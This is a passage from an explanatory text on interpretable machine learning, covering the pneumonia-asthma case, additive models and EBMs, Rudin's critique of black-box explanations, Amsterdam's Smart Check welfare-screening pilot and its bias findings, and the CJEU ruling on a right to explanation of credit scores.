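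## The pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective

Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP are attempts to explain models that nobody can read. The alternative is to build a readable model from the start, and the best-known case for doing so comes from a mid-1990s research project. The researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. One of their programs produced readable rules, one of which predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma than for other patients.

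Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* why the model treated asthma as protective. Pneumonia is more dangerous for people with asthma, so hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. The care worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients, and the model learned that asthma lowered the risk of death. This was true of patients who had received intensive care, but a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld that care from patients with asthma.

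Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset they had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, and on another they led by about 0.02. The researchers still judged the networks too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could correct that pattern by changing one weight.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned to treat asthma as protective, and they knew several ways to remove that pattern, such as retraining without the asthma patients. They worried that the networks might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody knew about. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia received aggressive treatment, as asthma patients did, a network might have learned to treat pregnancy as protective.

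### Why the test data could not expose the fault

The asthma patients in the test data had also gone to intensive care. Suppose that 5% of such patients die with intensive care and that 20% would die at home. A model trained on hospital records predicts 5%, which matches the death rate of the asthma patients in the test data. A model that predicted 20% would look badly wrong on this test, even though a doctor needs that figure when deciding whether to send someone home.

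The link between asthma and lower risk was real and held for new patients from the same source, so this was not overfitting in the strict sense. More data of the same kind would not have removed the link, and external validation at a hospital that treated asthma patients the same way would not have exposed the problem. The pattern would have failed only once hospitals acted on the predictions and changed the care, a distribution shift that the model itself would have caused. Doctors' treatment changed the outcome but was not recorded in any of the model's inputs, whereas in the first Epic sepsis alarm it was an input.

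Sending some asthma patients home at random would have revealed their risk without intensive care, but it would have been unethical. In the talk *Transparent ML*, Caruana (2017) imagines a model with data on a million patients and an AUROC of 0.95, and concludes that it isn't safe to use unless a human expert can understand and edit it. The asthma case shows that a high test score is not enough to establish that a model is safe. It is weaker evidence that someone must read the model, since a doctor who asked how hospitals treated each group of patients might have foreseen the problem from the data alone.

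### One curve per feature

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which covers 14,199 patients, 11% of whom died. They used a *generalised additive model*, or GAM, which converts each feature into a score and adds up the scores:

log odds of death = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆)

Logistic regression is the special case in which every f is a straight line. In a GAM each f can be a curve of any shape, and a person can read it from a graph. The curve for age, for example, is flat until 50, rises steeply from 66 to 90 and then levels off.

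The researchers also added pairwise terms, each of which depends on two features and appears as a heat map. They ranked all 1,035 possible pairs by how well each explained the errors left by the single-feature curves and kept ten, which gave the finished model 56 terms. They built a second model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and tested it on patients from the following year.

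| AUROC | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (a boosting method) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GAM with pairwise terms | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The readable model was the most accurate on the first task and nearly tied for first on the second. The pneumonia test set included only about 470 deaths, so the ranking of the leading models could be partly due to chance. The comparison didn't include a neural network, but the AAAS conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the readable model is as accurate as the best neural networks from the 1990s.

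Much of the GAM's advantage over logistic regression came from the shape of its curves. The logistic regression used ranges that doctors had chosen, such as ages 40 to 54. When the researchers gave the GAM the same ranges, its AUROC fell by about 0.01.

The new model had learned the asthma pattern too, and its graph made this obvious. Other graphs showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns the 1990s project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care. If so, these are the kind of hidden patterns that had led the researchers to reject the neural networks.

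### How an explainable boosting machine fits the curves

Microsoft researchers later released a widely used program for fitting such models, the *explainable boosting machine* (EBM). *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) describes the program. Like the second Epic sepsis model, an EBM uses gradient boosting, but each of its trees may use only one feature, so all the trees that use age add up to a single curve for age. Amsterdam's welfare office later chose an EBM for screening applications.

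Suppose that four equally large groups of patients stay in hospital for different average times: 2 days for young patients without a fever, 4 for young patients with one, 5 for old patients without a fever and 9 for old patients with one. The overall average is 5 days, and the program starts from there:

1. It looks at age alone. Young patients stay 2 days less than average and old patients 2 days more, so the age scores are −2 and +2.
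2. It looks at what age left unexplained. Patients without a fever stay 1.5 days less than predicted so far and patients with one stay 1.5 days more, so the fever scores are −1.5 and +1.5.
3. The predictions are now 1.5, 4.5, 5.5 and 8.5 days, each wrong by half a day. A fever adds 2 days for young patients and 4 for old ones, but a single fever score can only add the average, 3.
4. A pairwise term for age and fever adds or subtracts the missing half day in each group.

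A real EBM takes a tiny fraction of each step and cycles through the features many times, so that their order doesn't matter.

### Reading and editing a prediction

The pneumonia model's scores are in log odds, and its starting value of about −2.2 corresponds to a 10% risk of death. The example patient is an 86-year-old with asthma and a temperature above 41.5°C, whose other scores are all zero. Caruana and colleagues report a score of about +0.35 for that age and at least +1 for that fever. The asthma scores below are invented.

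| | As trained | Asthma term removed | Asthma term reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −2.20 | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| Age 86 | +0.35 | +0.35 | +0.35 |
| High fever | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Asthma | −0.50 | 0 | +0.50 |
| Total | −1.35 | −0.85 | −0.35 |
| Risk of death | 21% | 30% | 41% |

The edit changes predictions only for patients with asthma, and anyone can check its effect by addition. But the records contain too few asthma patients who went without intensive care to show which edit is right.

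In *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), Wang, Kale and colleagues worked with a physician to edit the same pneumonia model, using a program that lets people redraw its curves. They removed the asthma effect and called this conservative, since asthma may actually raise risk. They also changed the age curve, which dropped sharply after 100, because the physician feared that very old patients would miss care they needed. On a sample of 5,000 patients, the model wrongly classified two more survivors as likely to die after this second edit, lowering accuracy by 0.0004. The case for the edit therefore rests on the physician's judgement.

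### How readable curves can mislead

In the model's curve for age, pneumonia risk jumps at about 67. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might have changed patients' activity or health insurance. They also list overfitting and correlation with unmeasured factors as possible reasons for details like this, and they warn against reading the curves causally. Although the model is fully readable, a reader can't tell from the graph which explanation is correct.

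Correlated features make the problem worse. If every patient with asthma also had a record of wheezing and nobody else did, a model could give asthma −0.4 and wheezing 0, or asthma +0.6 and wheezing −1.0. The total would be −0.4 either way, so the predictions would be identical, but asthma would look protective in one model and dangerous in the other. Real features overlap less completely, but *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) found that different ways of fitting GAMs can produce equally accurate models that contradict each other.

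If developers try to fix the model by deleting the asthma feature and retraining, correlated features such as wheezing may absorb its effect, and the fault will be harder to see. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests that adding a missing feature that is highly correlated with asthma and retraining would probably make asthma raise the predicted risk. But if that feature were the intensity of treatment, a doctor would not know its value when deciding whether to admit the patient.

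Some models of this kind are readable only in principle. The model for returns to hospital had more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to inspect, so Caruana and colleagues showed the six that mattered most for each of three patients. Koike (2026) points out in *BAM* that the curves can also be too jagged to compare with medical or other expert knowledge. On data about bicycle rentals, adding pairwise terms cut an EBM's error from 100 to 49, but these terms are harder to read than single curves. Koike's alternative uses 15 pairwise terms, each shaped like one smooth hill or valley, and its error on the same data was 66.

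A reader also needs to know the subject to spot a model's faults. The asthma rule looked wrong because the researchers knew that asthma is dangerous, and a reader without medical knowledge might have accepted it. Wang and colleagues showed seven data scientists a loan model in which people with almost no debt appeared less likely to repay than people with a little more. They could all read the curve, but they disagreed about whether it contained a fault. Five thought it made sense, because people with little debt may have little experience of borrowing. Two of those five raised the score anyway, one of them to avoid punishing people for having no debt. A third left the trend in place, and a fourth wanted to ask finance experts first.

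### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. An explanation that matched the opaque model in every case could replace the model. Any other explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the user doesn't know which ones.

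An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs using features that the model doesn't use. If a model predicts arrests from age and criminal record, and both are correlated with race, a second model that uses race may imitate it well. Someone who took the second model as an explanation would wrongly conclude that the first one used race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, a score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions.

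COMPAS is also Rudin's main evidence that opacity can be unnecessary. It uses more than 130 inputs, and its owner keeps the formula secret. On data from Broward County in Florida, a program called CORELS found a short list of rules with similar rates of correct and false predictions. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
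- anyone with more than three earlier offences.

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. CORELS searches for the list that minimises this total:

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if doing so reduces the error by at least one percentage point, which also limits overfitting. Short lists also require less data entry, so there are fewer chances for mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, 73% of forms with 130 entries (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain at least one mistake.

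Rudin acknowledges that human experts designed COMPAS and that it might be interpretable if its owner published it, which limits the comparison. In Burrell's terms, its opacity comes from secrecy. The result shows that a long, secret questionnaire was no better than three rules, but it doesn't show that simple rules match the best machine learning. To support that claim, Rudin cites other studies in which interpretable and standard methods predicted re-arrest about equally well. Such ties may be easy to achieve if the available data are poor predictors of who will be arrested, because then no method can do well.

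Rudin argues more broadly that accuracy and interpretability don't necessarily conflict, and that they seldom do when the data is a table of meaningful features. In a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, entrants had to build an opaque model of loan defaults and then explain it. One team submitted an additive model instead and won a prize, and Rudin reports no difference in performance between the two kinds of model. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Because the team could read the results, it was able to correct errors in the data, which improved accuracy much more.

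Rudin also gives a theoretical reason why accurate simple models are plausible. Many different models can often fit a limited dataset almost equally well, and the larger and more varied this group is, the more likely it is to include a simple one. This doesn't guarantee that an accurate simple model exists for a given problem or that anyone can find it.

### Does readability cost accuracy on tables?

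Early comparisons supported Rudin. Nori and colleagues tested an EBM against four other methods on five datasets, and the EBM came first or tied for first on four. But they developed the EBM themselves and ran every method with its default settings. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Its own comparison covers 216 datasets but only interpretable methods, so it can't measure how their accuracy compares with that of black-box models.

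The benchmark *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) can compare both kinds of method because it ranks them on the same 51 datasets. It uses Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means that a method should win on 10 datasets for every one it loses. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports the standings for 99 entries in late October 2026. The last column shows the average share of each method's error that the best entry on each dataset would remove.

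| Method | Elo rating | Error the best entry would remove |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (the leader) | 1,957 | 4% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees), tuned | 1,400 | 17% |
| EBM, tuned | 1,254 | 21% |
| Linear models, tuned | 988 | 34% |

For the last three, "tuned" means that the testers tried many settings and combined the best results. The EBM came 58th. Based on these ratings, CatBoost should beat it on about 70% of datasets and the leader on about 98%. With default settings, the EBM's rating of 1,192 was close to those of two popular boosted-tree programs, XGBoost (1,209) and LightGBM (1,184). This helps explain the early results, but the boosted trees gained more from tuning.

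The leading entries are mostly *tabular foundation models*, which barely existed when Rudin wrote. These are large neural networks trained in advance on huge numbers of tables, many of them artificial. Given the labelled rows of a new table, such a network predicts the labels of the remaining rows without further training, using a calculation that nobody can follow.

An Elo rating shows how often a method wins but not by how much. If an EBM has an AUROC of 0.85, removing 21% of its error (its distance from 1) would raise the AUROC to 0.88. The gap was smaller in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), where an opaque model had an AUROC of 0.917 and an additive one 0.900. The paper describes this as a real loss and favours keeping the accurate model and explaining it afterwards, because on its datasets that lost little of what the additive model would have shown.

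Rudin is therefore right that a trade-off isn't inevitable, but the claim that it is usually negligible on tabular data no longer holds. TabArena is also limited as a test for the asthma case, because it splits each dataset at random and excludes data that shift over time. Treating asthma as protective would improve a model's score on such a test. BeyondArena, a newer benchmark, includes tests on later data, but none of its 41 methods is an EBM.

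A hospital would have to weigh a measured gain in accuracy, which varies in size from one problem to the next, against faults that neither test can reveal. This supports the milder of two laws Rudin proposes, which would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable models were on the same task. The stricter law would ban opaque models from some important decisions whenever an interpretable model performed equally well.

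### Images and text

An additive model needs features that mean something on their own, as age does. The brightness of a single pixel doesn't, because the same pixel may show lung in one X-ray and rib in the next. Pairwise terms don't solve this, because recognising even a simple shape depends on many pixels together, and an image 224 pixels wide and high already has about 1.26 billion pairs. Text has a similar problem, since the effect of "good" changes in "not good" and again in "not only good but cheap". *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that GAMs lose accuracy when such combinations of many features dominate, although they remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets.

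Rudin accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images, but offers one approach. A neural network learns typical parts of each class from the training pictures, such as the head or throat of a particular species of sparrow. It then compares parts of a new picture with these examples and adds up the weighted similarities to choose a class. Rudin reports that such networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they came from. Because the network actually uses the weighted sum to make its choice, the sum is in that respect a more faithful explanation than a heat map made afterwards. But a person still can't see how the network measures similarity. If it matches two patches of lung, they can't tell whether it responded to disease or to the scanner, which is also a problem with heat maps.

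## Amsterdam's readable model for screening welfare applications

Amsterdam tested an explainable boosting machine on real welfare applicants in 2023. The city had begun designing the model, called Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch), in 2019 to flag applications that might contain errors or fraud. Officials wanted it to reduce the number of investigations, increase the share that were justified, and show less bias than their caseworkers did. They cancelled the project after a pilot of a few months.

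Normally, a caseworker reads each application and sends doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to city figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and the applicant may have to wait for money in the meantime. The article comes from a joint audit by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Officials also had in mind a national scandal in which the Dutch government used an algorithm's risk profiles and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud.

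### The design and its safeguards

The city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 features, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. It gave each feature a readable score, added the scores, converted the total into a risk between 0 and 1, and flagged any application above 0.56. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and also postcodes, which can stand in for ethnic background.

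A flag led to a review by a staff member, not a rejection. Fatma Çapkurt (2025) explains in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* that the staff member first went through a checklist of six questions, including whether the model's three most important data points clearly indicated an unlawful application. The staff member then passed the case to an investigator or back to an ordinary income adviser. The application form disclosed the use of the algorithm and let people opt out, though nobody did.

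The city also assessed the risks to privacy and human rights, and sought advice from its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte. All three approved, but in March 2022 the Participation Council, a 15-member body of benefit recipients and their advocates, called for an end to the project. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that processing everyone's data to find them was disproportionate. The council also said that treating age as a sign of risk was discriminatory, according to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform. The developers removed age and some other variables but continued the project.

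### The first model and four measures of fairness

Before the pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published the first model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
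| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse on the last, because flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, so that needless investigations would fall equally on each group. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

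The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do before replacing a human process. The caseworkers' errors showed the opposite pattern, affecting women and Dutch nationals more often.

A model can't usually satisfy all four measures if the groups differ in the share of applications that deserve investigation, and adjusting the model can't settle which measure matters most. The table implies that 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of non-Dutch applicants deserved investigation. Suppose a model finds 60% of those cases in each group and wrongly flags 14 of every 100 applicants in each. It meets the city's standard exactly. Per 100 applicants, it rightly flags 28 Dutch people and 36 non-Dutch people, so 33% of the Dutch flags are wrong (14 of 42) but only 28% of the non-Dutch flags (14 of 50). Among people not worth investigating, it flags 26% of the Dutch (14 of 53) and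 35% of the non-Dutch (14 of 40).

### Reweighting the training data

To reduce the bias, the city changed how much each training case counted. Suppose, as an invented example, that the training data contain 100 people with a Western nationality, 40 of them labelled worth investigating, and 100 with a non-Western nationality, 60 of them labelled the same. Counting each of the 40 as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83 brings both totals to about 50. Among the people without that label, counting each of the 60 Western cases as 0.83 and each of the 40 non-Western cases as 1.25 brings those totals to about 50 as well. In the weighted data, nationality no longer predicts the label, so the model gains less from using features correlated with nationality.

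This largely worked on the earlier applications, and the shares of Western and non-Western applicants wrongly flagged became almost equal. The gap between men and women, which the city had not tried to correct, remained. The gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially, and so did the extra burden on full-time parents, a group the city had not checked. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal treatment of migrants overall could hide unfairness to smaller groups, such as migrant women.

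In the city's internal tests, the model's accuracy was also 20% higher than that of caseworkers. But the city had revised the model after seeing its results on the earlier applications, so those applications had become more like validation data than untouched test data, and a good result on them was weaker evidence about new applicants. The city had some warning of this. *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, from the Dutch statistics office (CBS), describes a 2020 study at the City of Amsterdam, which found that fairness formulas don't always work as promised and depend mainly on the quality of the original data.

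### The live pilot

Lighthouse says the pilot ran from June to August 2023, while city sources say it started in April. Smart Check scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408, or 26%, whereas caseworkers had flagged about 7%.

The bias had reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. Lighthouse also found that investigations increased, but each was about as likely as before to uncover a real problem.

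The city's final evaluation was more favourable. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, it found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile because, as Lighthouse notes, the model had fully replaced the old screening. The Pulitzer Center article describes people reviewing the same applications, but in Çapkurt's account they were checking the model's flags, so their reviews were not an independent comparison. A fair test would have sent a random sample of applications through the old process during the same months.

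### Possible causes

The training data contained far more cases worth investigating than the applications Smart Check would screen. More than half of the training cases had that label. As with the sepsis alarms, flags are less reliable when true cases are rarer, even if the model itself is no worse. For an invented classifier with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%, the difference is large:

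| Per 1,000 applications | 50% worth investigating | 7% worth investigating |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly flagged | 300 | 42 |
| Wrongly flagged | 50 | 93 |
| Share of flags that are right | 86% | 31% |

The 7% is only a rough estimate of the share of applications that contained problems, because it counts the ones caseworkers chose to flag.

The same difference makes a score of 0.56 misleading. If a model's scores are accurate on its training data and only the share of positive cases changes, the correction is:

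real odds = odds given by the score × (real-world odds / training odds)

A score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27. With half the training cases positive, the training odds are 1, and a real-world rate of 7% gives odds of 0.075. The corrected odds are 0.096, a probability of about 9%. An application that only just passed the threshold would have had about a 9% chance of being worth investigating. The city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94 to get the apparent 56% chance. The earlier test could not have exposed this problem, because about half the applicants in its published results were also worth investigating.

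Lighthouse also concludes that the threshold was probably too low and that raising it would have been easy. A higher threshold would have reduced needless investigations, but the model would have missed more real problems. It would not have fixed the model's ranking of applicants, and the low threshold doesn't explain why the bias changed direction.

The training cases also came from past investigations, so they mostly described people whom somebody had already found suspicious. The model learned which suspicions had proved justified, but in the pilot it had to screen everyone who applied. A new threshold can't correct this difference between the training cases and the applicants.

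Subjective labels are another possible cause. The city admitted that staff could interpret "worth investigating" differently. If they had judged one group more harshly, the model could have learned to do the same, though this doesn't explain the first model well, since its measured bias was the opposite of the caseworkers'. Staff judgements also determined which flags counted as wrong. If reviewers in the pilot more readily confirmed suspicions about non-Dutch applicants, fewer of those flags would have counted as mistakes, and the model would have appeared biased against Dutch nationals.

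The reweighting may have overcorrected for nationality, especially if the mix of applicants had changed in the roughly 15 months since the earlier test. Overcorrection can't easily explain the result for women, because the city had not reweighted by sex and the reweighted model still wrongly flagged men more often than women on the earlier applications.

Chance may also have contributed, because the pilot was short. If half the applicants were women and half of the 408 flags were wrong, a 22% difference would mean about 112 wrongly flagged women and 92 wrongly flagged men. A model with no bias would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 13% of the time. If three-quarters of the flags were wrong, the figure would be about 6%. On these assumptions, the city had reason to call its bias analysis inconclusive, although an inconclusive result doesn't show that the model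 was fair.

The auditors could not determine which of these causes mattered most. Lighthouse says that the cause of the decline in performance is difficult to identify, and that the reversal of the bias is even harder to explain than the excess of flags.

### What readability contributed

According to the City of Amsterdam's *fairness handbook*, the reason to use explainable models is that people can check whether a decision rests on correct assumptions. Smart Check allowed some of these checks. Staff could see the main reasons for a flag, and the journalists could make up an applicant and trace how the model reached a score. The Participation Council's objection to the use of age also led to a change, but raising it required only a list of the inputs, not a readable model.

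The scores for individual features could not show the bias, because the model did not use nationality or gender as features. A reader might see that having had several addresses raised an applicant's risk score and find this reasonable. The reader could not tell whether it led to more wrongful flags for migrants without knowing how often migrants move and what investigators found when they checked migrants' applications. The city discovered the bias by comparing outcomes between groups, which does not require a readable model.

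Readability could have helped someone notice and correct the mismatch in the training data. About half the training cases were positive, so Smart Check's starting value would have been close to 50%. A reader who knew that caseworkers flagged 7% of applications might have questioned that value, and could have lowered it directly. But anyone could also have found the mismatch by counting the training labels, without looking at the model.

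According to Çapkurt, applicants learned from the form that the city used an algorithm, but it is unclear whether those it flagged found out why they were flagged.

### What the city's openness made possible

Amsterdam gave Lighthouse Reports its code and documents at once, followed by several versions of the model. Lighthouse had fought for over a year for similar material in other investigations. European privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests, city staff ran them on the real data, and the city returned only totals. The tests covered eight ways of grouping applicants, before and after the reweighting, on the training and test data, the earlier applications and the pilot. *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as the first of its kind that Lighthouse knew of.

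Such access is rare. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, found comparatively few independent evaluations of systems that public bodies use. Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it had never tested whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias. In Amsterdam, outsiders were able to find the effect on parents that the city had missed. Çapkurt, vice-chair of the Personal Data Commission that had approved Smart Check, says her legal analysis was possible only because the city had disclosed how the system worked.

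The journalists also had to trust the totals, because they could not check them against individual records. They saw no sign that anyone had altered the figures, which largely agreed with internal reports. More seriously, the city could not reproduce some of its own work. Its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the overall findings were the same. It also could not recreate its original split between training and test data. Without that split, it is hard to measure the generalisation gap and so to tell whether Smart Check was overfitted in the strict sense.

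### A failure or a safeguard that worked

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not rule out discrimination with certainty. The city council agreed the following April. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

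Lighthouse calls the pilot a failure because the model was biased and no more effective than caseworkers. The pilot can also be seen as a safeguard, since the city tested the model on a limited number of people, measured the results and stopped. The comparison of outcomes was the part that worked. The consultations and impact assessments had not prevented the city from screening real applicants with a threshold that a short calculation would have called into question.

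De Zwart and the Participation Council thought better testing would not have solved the main problem. De Zwart argued that the city should not use people's past behaviour to judge what they will do, especially when they depend on welfare. He also argued that the city had not shown it needed the algorithm. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, said the existing process was discriminatory too, but she did not accept this as a reason to add an algorithm.

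Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, was dissatisfied with the decision because the city went back to a process that its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Çapkurt makes a related criticism of the alderman's reasoning, arguing that nobody can rule out bias with certainty, so the city needed to decide how much bias was acceptable and how to reduce it.

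The city accepts that uncertainty in its staff. The City of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter to the council apparently drafted in mid-2024, concedes that the city cannot prevent human bias altogether. It announces a pilot that will add random checks to those prompted by suspicion, to measure how far bias influences enforcement. Random checks would also show how often problems occur among people nobody had suspected, information that Smart Check's developers lacked.

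## A refused phone contract and the legal right to an explanation

It is unclear whether the welfare applicants whom Smart Check flagged in Amsterdam ever learned why. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a woman, called CK in court documents, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy. She went to court to learn the reasons for the rating. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in her case that people have a right to an explanation of such decisions.

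The case is about what a company must tell a person its score has harmed. The agency had deployed its score, but the judgment doesn't describe the model behind it or how well it predicted unpaid bills, so readers can't tell from the judgment whether the score was overfitted.

### The litigation in Austria

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract, but the person can then contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions.

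CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her this information. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the agency challenged the order, arguing that it did not have to disclose anything more because of a trade secret. It had already sent CK a score and told her it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand how the agency had produced the score.

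The ruling became final, but Dun & Bradstreet sent her nothing further. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough. CK challenged that decision in the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to disclose. The expert listed four items:

- the personal data the agency had processed, such as her date of birth and address
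- the mathematical formula
- the value the formula gave CK for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

The expert added that the agency should give CK a list of the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

The information CK had received showed that her credit standing was very good, yet the assessment behind the refusal had rated her as unable to pay even €10 a month. Even a clear and accurate explanation of the good rating would not have explained the bad one, so the Vienna court had good reason to want a check. In 2022 it asked the CJEU how much the agency had to disclose, whether CK had to be able to verify it, and how far trade secrets could limit disclosure.

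### How credit scores came within the rule

The CJEU suspended CK's case for 14 months because it was already considering a similar one from Germany. A consumer there was refused credit because of a score from SCHUFA, a large credit agency. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* explains that the consumer asked SCHUFA about the logic behind the score and wanted it to erase the data. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the German case was the CJEU's first chance to interpret Article 22.

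The dispute was over whether an agency that only calculates a score makes a "decision". If it doesn't, customers can be left without an explanation from anyone, because the agency has no decision to explain and the bank that made the decision may not know the agency's formula.

The CJEU closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), holding that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when it agrees, carries out or ends a contract. According to a passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, a low SCHUFA score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

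The rule doesn't cover every score. A lender that often approves people with low scores may not be drawing strongly on the scores. So whether an agency owes an explanation depends partly on how its customers use the score, which the agency may not know. The judgment also left open what the explanation must contain, so the Vienna court did not withdraw its questions to the CJEU.

### What the CJEU required

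The CJEU ruled that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process works and of its result in their own case. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in plain language, so that the person can understand and contest the decision. The company can't avoid this duty by pointing out that its system is complex.

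Sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet this standard, because the CJEU considered neither concise and intelligible enough. The expert, however, had treated the formula as part of the minimum disclosure.

Under the words "actually applied", the explanation must be faithful, and under the plain-language requirement, a layperson must be able to follow it. An explanation of a short additive score can meet both requirements. But if the score is the sum of hundreds of decision trees, any concise explanation must leave something out and, as Rudin objects, will be wrong in some cases. The court did not specify how much simplification is acceptable.

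The CJEU also dealt with CK's two conflicting results. If the agency had never sent her the profile that the phone company used, she was entitled to it. The agency also had to explain how it had reached that result and why it differed from the one it had sent her.

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a company's trade secrets. The CJEU ruled that such a blanket exclusion was incompatible with the GDPR. A company that claims a trade secret must now show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, which could include the expert's list of scores.

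CK therefore has no guaranteed way to check an explanation herself, but an official can check it for her. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary, calls this a first step, since consumers still have no direct right to learn how an agency weights their data. The CJEU only interprets EU law, so it left the Vienna court to decide what Dun & Bradstreet must disclose.

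### A counterfactual explanation of a simple score

According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company could explain its decision by telling the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. In the judgment, the CJEU says only that the Vienna court could find such information sufficient, although the legal commentary presents it as a requirement.

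This is a *counterfactual explanation*. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed it in 2017 as a way to explain automated decisions to the people affected without revealing the whole model. It gives the smallest change to a person's data that would have changed the outcome. For an applicant with data x, a program searches for alternative data x′ that

minimise distance(x, x′), subject to score(x′) ≥ pass mark

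Suppose a phone company uses this invented score and accepts anyone with at least 400 points:

score = 300 + 3 × age + 10 × years at current address − 40 × unpaid bills

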